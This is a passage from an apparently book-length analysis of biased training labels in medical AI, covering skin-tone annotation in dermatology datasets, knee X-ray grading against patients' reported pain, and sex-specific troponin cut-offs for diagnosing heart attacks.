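Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, tested the labels more directly by comparing copies of the same photograph. The atlases contained many such copies, sometimes cropped, mirrored or differently lit, and annotators had labelled them separately. Using software, they found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images, and a manual check confirmed that 98% were duplicates. The skin type labels differed in 803 pairs. In 199, they were more than one type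 apart, and in the worst cases one copy was labelled type I and the other type V. The diagnosis differed in 93 pairs.

More than half of these near-identical pairs had two different skin types, although most differed by only one step. This is mainly evidence of label noise, and doesn't show whether annotators tended to choose too light or too dark a type. The auditors also found pictures of plants, animals and microscope slides, and noticed that the original researchers had used the same images both to choose the best version of their model and to report its accuracy. Duplicates can also inflate accuracy, because a model can score well by recognising a photograph it has already seen. Removing them leaves 11,394 images.

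### The Monk scale and the annotator's region

The Monk Skin Tone scale, by Ellis Monk of Harvard University, has ten tones and describes how skin looks rather than how it burns. Schumann and colleagues tested it with portraits of 19 people whose correct tones Monk had chosen. Five trained annotators from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled every image.

Annotators within a country agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1, but labels differed significantly between countries. In a smaller test with ten professional photographers, those in India placed one person at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. That example is suggestive at best, because only three of the dozens of images tested showed a significant difference.

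The median label across all five countries was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend two annotators from each of five regions, ten in all, whereas most projects use three. They also suggest that developers who know where a system will be used might hire annotators there. The two suggestions can conflict because local annotators may capture how people in one country see skin tone, but their labels would be hard to compare with those from another country.

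The annotator's profession can also affect skin tone labels. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing, which is sensible in a clinic, whereas photographers judged the tone shown in the picture.

Skin tone labels for the medical images in SCIN also differed by region. Ward and colleagues had one annotator in the United States and one in India label each submission on the Monk scale, and the two sets of labels had different distributions. With only one annotator per country for each submission, cultural differences are hard to separate from individual habits. Annotators can also disagree when they have detailed guidance. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), Matias, Lobo and colleagues gave annotators ten pages of instructions for labelling faces, but the annotators agreed exactly only 38.8% of the time. They were within one tone of each other 88% of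 the time. Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.935, because on an ordered scale it counts near misses as small disagreements.

### How wrong tone labels spoil a fairness test

Imagine a system that diagnoses 80% of light-skinned patients correctly and 60% of dark-skinned ones. A test set has 80 images of light skin and 20 of dark. Annotators mistake 8 of the light images for dark and 4 of the dark ones for light. The "dark" group now contains 16 dark and 8 light images, so its measured accuracy is

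(16 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8)/24 = 67%.

The "light" group's accuracy is (72 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6)/76 = 79%. The measured gap is 12 points when the real gap is 20, so a developer might decide that the system is nearly fair.

Errors in labelling skin tone can also create a gap in measured accuracy. If annotators mistake light skin in dim photographs for dark skin, the "dark" group will contain too many dim photographs. A system that is less accurate on dim photographs will then look biased, even if skin tone itself doesn't affect its accuracy.

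Calculating skin tone from the pixels avoids human opinion but not this problem. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π,

where L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its position between blue and yellow. Lighting changes both, and the formula ignores redness altogether. On Fitzpatrick17k, Groh and colleagues found that ITA came within one type of the human label for only 46–70% of images, depending on the method. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared four published ways of turning ITA into skin tones. They disagreed so much on one popular dataset that earlier findings about fairness on it are unsafe.

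The measured accuracy gap also depends on the number of skin-tone groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), one model's gap grew from 8.1 to 11.2 percentage points when the researchers divided the same patients into six groups instead of three. Finer groups can reveal disparities that are averaged out in broader ones, but they are smaller, so chance differences between them are larger.

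These errors can spread to other datasets. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends that developers stop paying people to label skin tone and instead use a classifier trained on Fitzpatrick17k. It describes the classifier as more than 95% accurate in outside tests, and proposes correcting unfairness by setting a different cut-off for each skin type. Such a classifier may have learned the annotators' habits along with the skin types, and a patient it misclassified would get the wrong cut-off.

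### Redness and pigment in SkinCon

Concept bottleneck models identify the signs in an image before giving a diagnosis, so that a doctor can check and correct the reasoning. Training them requires images labelled with those signs. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) supplied such labels for 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images and the 656 images in DDI. One dermatologist marked which of 48 signs each image showed.

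A second dermatologist checked 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of the marks. But they saw only the signs already marked and ticked those that seemed right, so the check could not reveal signs the first dermatologist had missed. Two other dermatologists later labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. That figure is also inflated, because most signs are absent from most pictures and agreement on absent signs counts towards it.

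In October 2026, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, tested whether the marks on the Fitzpatrick17k images depended on skin tone. A raw comparison would mislead, since some diseases are redder than others and more common in one group's pictures. The researchers therefore compared images of the same disease, using the model

log odds(sign marked) = baseline for the disease + β × (1 if the skin is dark, 0 if light).

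The odds ratio for dark skin relative to light skin is e^β. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,176 images of light skin (types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI).

| Sign | Odds ratio in the dermatologist's marks |
|---|---|
| Erythema (redness from inflammation) | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation (darker patches) | 6.19 |
| Hypopigmentation (lighter patches) | 4.50 |

An odds ratio of 0.17 for redness (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23) would mean that if the dermatologist marked redness on 60% of light-skin images of a disease, they would mark it on about 20% of dark-skin images. Small bumps and scaling, two signs that don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference. The pattern also held with a second set of skin-type labels from another company, so the faults in the first set can't easily explain it.

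Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on the marks without giving it anyone's skin type. On images it had not seen, its odds ratio for redness was 0.25. The pattern looks weaker because the model gives probabilities, while the dermatologist gave yes-or-no answers. When the researchers converted the probabilities to yes or no, the ratio was 0.17 again. The model had evidently learned from the images themselves to predict redness less often on dark skin.

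### Missed redness or less redness

Whether the redness labels are biased depends on what they are meant to record. Pigment makes redness harder to see, and inflamed dark skin often looks violet or dusky. Leaving "erythema" unmarked on such skin may be correct if the term means redness visible in the photograph, but if it means inflammation, the omission is an error that mostly affects dark-skinned patients. A doctor who wants to know how severe the eczema is needs the label to record inflammation.

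The researchers looked for omissions by searching captions of the same images, using captions that other dermatologists had checked. If SkinCon had missed more redness on dark skin, captions for images marked "no erythema" should mention redness more often for dark skin than for light. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81. The comparison included only 109 images, so it neither confirms nor rules out missed redness. The dermatologists who checked the captions had also seen only the photographs, so they could have missed the same signs.

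The most plausible explanation for much of the difference is still that labellers missed redness on dark skin, where it is harder to see. There is no obvious reason for the same diseases to inflame dark skin so much less. But pictures of one disease can differ in stage, treatment and lighting, and nobody had examined the patients. The difference in pigment labels is probably at least partly real, because inflammation leaves dark or light patches more often in darker skin. If so, forcing those labels to be equal across skin tones would make them less accurate.

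Li and colleagues tried three methods for finding label errors, each using a model trained on the labels being checked. All three were worse at finding redness mentioned in the captions but not marked in SkinCon than a prediction based only on how often each disease is red. The caption writers may have mentioned redness because they expected it for that disease, which would favour the simpler method. One of the three flagged "erythema present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light, and "erythema absent" labels only about half as often. Following its suggestions would have deleted more redness from the dark-skin labels.

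Li and colleagues recommend labelling instructions that describe how colour signs look on dark skin, and an independent review of suspected errors. They have not tested whether better instructions would change the labels. An in-person examination recorded when the photograph is taken would be a better reference than another opinion about the photograph.

### Observed and inferred harms

Patients with dark skin received worse care before these AI systems existed. Daneshjou and colleagues cite evidence that doctors in the United States diagnose skin cancer at later stages in patients with skin of colour, which leads to more illness and death. Li and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Ben-Gashir and colleagues, who warned that relying on redness scores may mask severe eczema in Black children.

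The harm from AI is mostly inferred. On DDI, DeepDerm missed 37 of the 48 cancers in dark skin and 15 of the 49 in light skin. A patient who trusted a false negative might delay seeing a doctor, but no patient relied on DeepDerm, a research system that the team built to resemble a well-known earlier one. Similarly, the SkinCon study shows that a model repeated a pattern in its labels, but not that any child got too little treatment for eczema.

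The second half of Groh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing AI's effect on care. Doctors could revise their diagnosis after seeing a suggestion from an AI system that was about equally accurate on every skin type. With its help, primary-care doctors' leading diagnosis was right 22% of the time on the eight main diseases, up from 13%, but the gap between light and dark skin widened by 5 percentage points. Dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. The researchers suspect that the primary-care doctors knew too little about dark skin to tell which suggestions to reject. The doctors were diagnosing photographs on a website, so no patient was affected, but the result suggests that accurate labels and an equally accurate system may not be enough if the doctor using it knows too little about disease on dark skin.

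## Knee X-rays graded by radiologists or by patients' pain

A radiologist can apply a grading scale exactly as instructed and still produce skewed labels if the scale leaves out a kind of damage that is more common in one group of patients. Diagnostic thresholds that fit one sex better cause a similar problem. Grading scales for knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint's cartilage breaks down and the surrounding bone changes shape, may leave out damage that is more common in Black patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade.

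The two main explanations call for different treatment. Stress or other conditions outside the knee may make the same damage hurt more, in which case psychological or social support might help. Alternatively, the grade may miss painful damage inside the knee, leaving patients without physiotherapy or surgery they need.

### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*, proposed grading joints from 0 to 4. Cartilage doesn't show on an ordinary X-ray, so radiologists judge its loss by how much the gap between the bones has narrowed. They also look for osteophytes, which are bony spurs at the edge of the joint, and for hardened or misshapen bone.

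| Grade | Bony spurs | Gap between the bones | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
| 2 | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Moderate | Definite narrowing | Some hardening, possible deformity |
| 4 | Large | Marked narrowing | Severe hardening, definite deformity |

*Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) reports that the 1957 article didn't specify which features belong to which grade. Later researchers assigned the features to grades differently, and a review of studies published up to 2006 found five versions of the scale in use.

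Kellgren had earlier studied rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England. To test the new scale, two readers graded 510 X-rays of various joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64, chosen at random from an urban population. Later writers often say that the scale was based on white British patients. This is very likely true, since the sample came from an English town in the 1950s, but they seem to have inferred it from the country's population at the time rather than from a record of the patients' race.

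An old scale from a narrow sample isn't necessarily skewed. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* found, in data from five racial or ethnic populations, that the grade was strongly associated with pain, even in knees with mild disease. But Kohn and colleagues point out that the scale can't score a knee whose joint space has narrowed without bony spurs, and that it doesn't cover arthritis behind the kneecap.

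Such a blind spot could bias the labels against one group. Suppose that 100 patients in each of two groups have equally painful damage. In group A, 80 have spurs and 20 have only narrowing; in group B, the numbers are 60 and 40. A radiologist who follows the scale perfectly will miss 20 cases in group A and 40 in group B. A second radiologist who did the same would miss the same cases, though in practice agreement on the grade varies widely. Kohn and colleagues cite reliabilities from 0.51 to 0.89 in earlier studies and 0.38 in a later one that used standard front views.

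The grade is also a common training label. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* describes it as the standard for assessing the disease, as the World Health Organization did in 1961. In *DL Models Show Bias in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* (Dargan, 2023), researchers at the Mayo Clinic report that a network trained to predict the grade did better on men's knees in four of the five grades, although the data contained more women. The network's performance differed slightly or not at all between white and non-white patients. These results are little evidence of whether the grade itself is fair, because the researchers counted the network as right whenever it matched the grade.

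### Training a network on reported pain

In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that labelled knee X-rays with patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients had X-rays at up to five visits over four years. Counting each knee at each visit separately gave 36,369 observations.

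Patients answered a questionnaire about how often their knee hurt and how much it hurt during activities such as straightening the leg. Their answers were converted to a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers used 25,049 radiographs, counted per knee, from 2,877 patients to build the network, and set aside 11,320 from another 1,295 patients for validation.

The network received only the X-ray. Training adjusted it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

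(P − P̂)² + λ Σ (C_j − Ĉ_j)².

P is the pain the patient reported, the C_j are 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and the hats mark the network's predictions. λ sets the weight of the second part, which Pierson's team included to steer the network towards medically meaningful features. Radiologists' labels therefore still influenced the training, but the final severity score was the network's prediction of pain.

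In the validation set, this score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Neither predicts a particular patient's pain well. Such a score can still explain a good part of the average difference in pain between two groups, which is what the researchers wanted to understand.

### How much of the gap each score accounts for

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, 97% of whom were white. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. To see how much of the gap remained between patients with equally severe disease, the researchers fitted the equation

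pain = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + c × severity.

Here b is the average pain gap between Black and other patients with the same severity score. Adjusting for the Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the gap from 10.6 to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it from 10.6 to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for (10.6 − 9.7)/10.6, or about 9%, of the gap (95% interval 3–16%), and the network's score for (10.6 − 6.1)/10.6, or about 43% (95% interval 33–56%).

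The researchers repeated the calculation for patients with incomes below $50,000 and for those without a college degree. These groups overlap with the Black patients, 63% of whom had lower incomes, compared with 34% of the other patients.

| Pain gap | No adjustment | Same grade | Same network score | Grade accounts for | Network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
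| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

"Accounts for" is a statistical phrase and doesn't mean "causes". The fall in b always equals c multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average severity scores. For the network, c was about 0.9, so a fall of 4.5 points means its average scores for Black and other patients differed by about 5 points. The calculation doesn't show whether that difference reflects damage that the grade misses or something else in the X-ray that correlates with being Black.

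The grades did show more disease in Black patients, with 56% of their knees at grade 2 or above, compared with 46% overall. Grade was also about as strongly related to pain in Black patients as in others. But at every grade, Black patients reported more pain, by a roughly constant amount. This gap could arise if the scale misses some painful damage, or if stress adds to Black patients' pain regardless of grade.

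### Whether the network reads race

Software can tell a patient's race from a knee X-ray, which radiologists can't reliably do. In *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race* (2023), Yi, Xin and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to distinguish white from non-white patients. The network had an AUC of 0.98 on that dataset and 0.79 on 150 images from two other centres.

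Black patients in the training data reported more pain, so a network that identified them from their X-rays could learn to predict extra pain for them whatever the state of the joint. Pierson and colleagues checked for this. Their score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. It also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did when they analysed Black patients and other patients separately.

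These checks show that the network learned more than race, but it may also have used race. Suppose it measured damage correctly and then added 3 points of predicted pain to every knee that looked like a Black patient's. It would still rank the knees within each group in the same order, so it would pass both checks. Yet the extra 3 points would reduce the gap by about another 2.7 points, and the network would appear to account for an additional quarter of it.

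A different experiment in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers retrained the network without Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on equally large sets from which they had removed other patients instead. On average, those five networks reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. The network trained without Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much as the grade, or by roughly a fifth. That network had almost no opportunity to learn that Black patients report more pain, so a racial shortcut probably doesn't explain its result.

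Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference between 2.3 and 4.9 to diversity, because including Black patients in the data lets the network learn painful features that are more common in their knees. This is plausible, but including them also lets the network learn the shortcut, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The remaining gap is some evidence against heavy use of the shortcut, because a network that made full use of race would get Black patients' average pain about right, and this one still underestimated it by more than 5 points relative to other patients. The safest reading is that at least a fifth of the gap corresponds to something visible in the X-ray other than race, and that the share may be as high as the published 43%.

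The clinic where an X-ray was taken is another possible shortcut. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that identified the clinic from the same dataset's X-rays with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes also differed between clinics. Pierson's team had already tested for this by training on four of the five sites and testing on the fifth, with each site held out in turn. These networks accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade. Recognising a familiar clinic can't explain that result. The drop from the original network's 43% could mean that it used some clues about the clinic, or only that the new networks had less training data.

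### What the network may be seeing

The network still reduced the racial gap 4.5 times as much as the grade did when the researchers sorted its scores into five bands of the same sizes as the grades. The sorting removed any advantage the network had from its finer scale, since its score can take any value and the grade has only five. The bands matched the grade for only 49% of knees, so the network ranked the knees in a noticeably different order.

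The network also seemed to use more than the features radiologists already record. The grade and 18 other recorded features explained 73% of the variation in its score, and adjusting for them did not change the score's relationship with pain. This evidence is limited because radiologists had scored most of those features only in people who developed osteoarthritis of at least grade 2 in one knee, and Pierson and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. Some of what the network found may therefore be visible to any radiologist who looks for it.

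The researchers could not say which features mattered. Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher who wasn't involved, suggested in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that the network may detect bone beginning to harden just below the cartilage. Elizabeth Krupinski, who studies how radiologists perceive images, noted that people have trouble distinguishing fine textures in an X-ray. For the 22% of observations that came with an MRI, radiologists' scores of cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow damage accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's reading of the plain X-ray accounted for 52%. This could be a striking success for the network, or a reason to suspect that some of the information it uses has little to do with damage.

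A newer study, *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, also found information in X-rays beyond the grade. It used images of patients' other knee to predict whether that knee would be replaced within five years. Among knees with the same grade, each standard deviation increase in predicted risk was associated with three times the rate of surgery (a hazard ratio of 3.01), while the grade added almost nothing. But software had assigned those grades, and the network might have added less to a radiologist's grades. When the researchers blacked out the main joint region, the network's AUC fell only from 0.837 to 0.800, so much of the information it used was evidently available elsewhere in the image.

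Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that the work showed "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else", and argued that AI would otherwise fail to capture it. The argument fails if an X-ray contains clues to race, weight or clinic, because a network can use those to predict pain that comes from elsewhere. Weight alone can't explain the network's advantage over the radiologists' grade, which held within each of four weight bands. Still, more than half of the racial gap in pain remained after adjustment for the network's score. The journal article makes the more cautious claim that much of the pain stems from factors within the knee.

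### Pain as a training label

Patients are the obvious people to label how much pain they feel. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in arthritis pain, told The Science Writer that self-reports would always be the best way to measure pain. HealthExec's *Want less bias in medical AI?* describes a *Lancet* opinion piece that uses the knee study to argue that patients should have input in training medical AI.

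If the label is meant to record joint damage, reported pain is only a proxy, and it can be biased too. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* lists mood, expectations, earlier experiences and social surroundings among the influences on how people respond to pain. Another is sensitisation, in which the nervous system amplifies pain signals. Mickle, Domenico and colleagues, in *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults*, examine social and environmental reasons for racial differences in pain. When such influences are stronger in one group, equally damaged knees will get different labels, much as labels based on the cost of care differ between equally ill patients who receive different amounts of it.

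Ceccon and colleagues' experiment suggested that a model can learn such a slant only if it can tell the groups apart. Otherwise, the influence of stress would remain in the unexplained gap. Knee X-rays contain clues to race, so anyone who uses pain labels to measure damage needs to test for shortcuts, even if every patient answered the questionnaire honestly.

Patients' reports can be less vulnerable to this problem when the label is a change over time. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* predicts which patients will not report a worthwhile improvement after knee replacement. If one patient always rates pain 10 points worse than another, the difference is there before and after the operation, so it cancels out. The study found no racial difference in who reached its thresholds, though it covered only one medical centre, where 11.2% of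 the patients were Black. It also included only patients whom surgeons had already chosen to operate on, so it can't show whether others would have benefited.

### Who gets a new knee

Black patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative had lower odds of knee surgery than other patients (odds ratio 0.78) and higher odds of taking opioids (2.17). The X-ray grade could contribute to both differences. Formal guidelines for surgery require only some evidence of damage on an X-ray, but patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. Kohn and colleagues say that some insurers want the grade on file before they approve a knee replacement.

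Pierson and colleagues simulated how a different measure might change eligibility for surgery. When a knee qualified if the patient reported severe pain and the grade was at least 3, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. The share rose to 22% when they replaced the grade with the network's score, set so that the same total number of knees counted as severe. The share of Black patients' knees that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

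Part of this increase results from the design. A knee qualifies only if it has both severe pain and a high score, and the network was trained to predict pain, so the knees it scores highly are more likely to be painful. The share that qualified also rose among patients with lower incomes (from 10% to 13%) and those without a degree (from 9% to 14%). If the network partly detects race from the X-rays, some of the newly eligible knees would qualify for that reason and not because of damage that surgery could remove. The researchers call the analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions or patients' recovery.

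A newer study of a much larger group of patients found evidence that the mismatch between pain and grade is common and affects care. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, studied 33,553 patients in a US health system. An algorithm sorted the 20,030 patients with pain scores into three groups, putting together patients who were similar in age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had a median pain score of about 8 out of 10 and an average grade of 2.5. Another had a lower pain score, about 4, but a higher average grade, 2.9. Black patients made up 54% of the first group and 29% of the second.

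The group in more pain had a lower rate of knee replacement, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. Obesity was also more common in this group, which could make surgeons hesitate to operate, and the analysis did not adjust for it separately. Software had graded these X-rays too, and the study did not try Pierson's network on them, so it provides evidence that the problem exists but does not test the proposed solution.

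Models that predict knee surgery are trained on who had an operation, which is different from who needed one. If Black patients have had fewer operations for the same disease, these models may predict fewer for them in future. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* leaves out the Kellgren-Lawrence grade so that no expert has to read the X-ray, but takes race and reported pain as inputs.

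Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of an AI decision aid that was built on patients' reports and does not read X-rays for hidden damage. Some of the 129 participants, who were all considering knee replacement, received the aid, while the others received only educational material. The aid improved the quality of patients' decisions and the extent to which patients and doctors made them together. A comparable trial of Pierson's network would have to follow patients whose knees are severe by the network's rating but not by the radiologists' grade, and test whether surgery relieves their pain.

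## Heart and liver diagnoses in women

For many diagnoses, a laboratory measures how much of a substance is in the blood, and doctors compare the result with a cut-off to decide whether the patient has a condition. If healthy women and men have different levels, a single cut-off can skew the diagnoses even when every measurement is exact.

The main example is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Mills, Newby and colleagues explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* that there is no gold standard for diagnosing a heart attack that is independent of troponin, so cardiologists can't choose the cut-off by testing which value works best. Instead, they use the level that only one in a hundred healthy people exceeds. For one common test, that level is 16 nanograms per litre in women, 34 in men and about 26 when the sexes are combined.

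Suppose a woman's troponin peaks at 20 and a man's at 42.5. Both are 25% above the limit for their own sex, but with a single cut-off of 26, only the man is classed as having heart-muscle injury. A heart-attack diagnosis requires both injury and evidence that the heart was short of blood, so the woman can't receive one whatever her symptoms.

The new definition, issued by four international heart organisations in August 2026, includes sex-specific cut-offs in its definition of "injury", whereas the 2018 version only recommended them. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes a 47-year-old woman whose doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, which showed a 90% blockage. The case illustrates the concern but doesn't prove that the cut-off was at fault,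 because a blockage isn't itself a heart attack.

### The High-STEACS trial

High-STEACS tested sex-specific troponin cut-offs on 48,282 patients with suspected heart attacks at ten Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) analysed the results separately for men and for women, who made up 47% of the patients.

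Throughout the trial, laboratories ran both an older troponin test and a newer, more sensitive one. At first, doctors saw only the older result, with the same cut-off for women and men (40 or 50, depending on the hospital). The researchers then randomly assigned hospitals to switch early or late to the newer test, with cut-offs of 16 for women and 34 for men. Because every patient had both tests, the researchers could count the patients whose label changed.

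| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-muscle injury by the older test | 3,521 | 5,068 |
| Heart-muscle injury by the newer test and cut-offs | 4,991 (+42%) | 5,369 (+6%) |
| Angiogram, before and after the switch | 18% → 26% | 38% → 46% |
| Procedure to open or bypass an artery | 10% → 15% | 26% → 34% |
| New heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% → 17% | 18% → 15% |

The last three rows cover patients with heart-muscle injury by the newer test.

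The 42% increase reflects both the sex-specific cut-offs and the more sensitive test introduced at the same time. Of the 1,470 newly identified women, 901 had levels above 26, so the newer test would have identified them even with a single cut-off of 26. The other 569 were identified only because of the lower female cut-off. By this count, the newer test with a single cut-off would have raised the number of women identified with injury by 26%.

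Within a year, 13% of these 569 women had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, the same proportion as among the 901, compared with 2% of women without injury. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, an earlier study, reports that 25% of women whose heart attacks were detected only with the newer test and sex-specific cut-offs died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of women without a heart attack. Older age and other illnesses did not explain the difference.

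But being at risk doesn't mean a woman has had a heart attack. In High-STEACS, two doctors independently reviewed the records of patients with heart injury, and a third resolved disagreements. Among the newly identified women they could classify, 32% had had a classic heart attack, in which a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot forms. In 53%, something other than a shortage of blood to the heart had caused the injury.

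The new labels led to more treatment for both sexes but did not close the gap between them. Even among patients with a classic heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram after the switch. Women's outcomes did not improve within a year (adjusted hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.33), and the improvement among men was not statistically significant (0.85, 0.71 to 1.01). Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that women received less treatment and that the treatments may work less well for them.

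*Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* reports more encouraging results over five years. Reclassified patients who arrived after the switch to the new test had fewer heart attacks or deaths than those who arrived before it. The benefit was greatest for patients whose heart injury had a cause other than a heart attack. Most reclassified patients were women, so the new label may have helped women even when it didn't lead to a heart-attack diagnosis.

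### Changing only the cut-off

In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Bima (2025) later isolated the effect of the cut-off by using the newer test throughout. Cardiologists diagnosed 7,137 patients twice, once with a single cut-off and once with sex-specific ones. Only 27 diagnoses changed, with 12 women gaining a heart-attack diagnosis and 15 men losing one. The number of women with the diagnosis rose from 348 to 360, or by about 3%.

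This is compatible with the much larger figure from High-STEACS because the cardiologists were labelling heart attacks, and many of the newly identified women in Scotland had injury without a heart attack. The cardiologists also had repeated troponin measurements. Troponin usually keeps rising for hours after a heart attack, so most patients who have had one eventually exceed both cut-offs. The choice of cut-off therefore matters much more for a model trained to predict "injury" than for one trained on cardiologists' final diagnoses.

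On arrival at hospital, the single troponin cut-off detected 77% of women's heart attacks and 79% of men's. Sex-specific cut-offs detected 85% of women's and 74% of men's. Bima concludes that sex-specific cut-offs create a disparity and favours the single one. However, the diagnoses behind these percentages also depended on troponin. If cardiologists failed to diagnose a woman's heart attack because her troponin level was too low, it would not count among those the cut-off missed, so similar detection rates can't prove that a single cut-off is fair.

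Other studies have also found that sex-specific cut-offs have little effect. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* describes 2,734 patients tested for troponin T, a related protein. The cut-offs changed the diagnosis of two women and one man. In a Swedish study of 12,489 patients, described in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, sex-specific cut-offs raised heart-attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no clear effect on later cardiovascular outcomes.

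A single cut-off for men and women can also be safe for a different purpose, ruling out heart attacks. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* reports on 16,792 patients whose doctors used one low threshold to identify those at low risk. Fewer than five of the low-risk patients had a heart attack or died of heart disease within 30 days.

Two large trials should provide better evidence on diagnosis. CODE-MI compares a lower troponin cut-off for women with a single cut-off for both sexes, and has 24,000 participants according to Veeva's *hs ctn optimizing the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction injury in women*. *DANSPOT* is introducing sex-specific cut-offs at 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres.

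The same diagnosis can follow different rules in different places. In *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice*, researchers used sex-specific cut-offs to diagnose Scottish patients and a single cut-off for Swedish patients. A developer who pooled such records would train a model on labels that meant slightly different things for women in each country.

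### What CoDE-ACS counts as a heart attack

In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) used data from 10,038 High-STEACS patients to develop CoDE-ACS, a model that scores the probability of a heart attack from 0 to 100. The model uses the troponin level itself rather than a cut-off, along with age, sex, symptoms, electrocardiogram results and other measurements. But cut-offs still affected its training labels, because clinicians reviewed only patients whose troponin exceeded the limit for their sex, and everyone else was labelled as not having had a heart attack.

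Sex-specific limits avoided the most obvious source of label bias. On 10,286 patients from seven other studies, the model had an AUC of 0.953, and a low score ruled out a heart attack about equally well in women and men. High scores were less reliable for women. Among patients who scored 61 or more, clinicians diagnosed a heart attack in 78.5% of men and 67.5% of women.

A gap like this can arise without any error in the labels. Suppose a test detects 80% of heart attacks and correctly clears 95% of other patients, and 15% of the men tested and 10% of the women have had a heart attack. For every 100 men, the test flags 12 who have had a heart attack and about 4 who have not. For every 100 women, it flags 8 who have had one and 4.5 who have not. About 74% of the men it flags have had a heart attack, compared with 64% of the women, even though it detects heart attacks and clears other patients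 at the same rates in both sexes. Doudesis and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects either real differences in the probability of a heart attack or the way the seven studies recruited patients.

Missed diagnoses could also contribute. Lee and colleagues warned that the High-STEACS reviewers may have missed classic heart attacks in women, because women had about half as many angiograms as men. Without an angiogram, a reviewer has less evidence of a blocked artery and may attribute the injury to something else. The reviewers diagnosed a classic heart attack in 46% of the women they classified and 64% of the men. Part of that difference is probably real, since heart tracings also showed signs of reduced blood supply less often in women (27% against 36%). If reviewers in the later studies missed heart attacks in women too, some of the model's apparent false alarms were correct.

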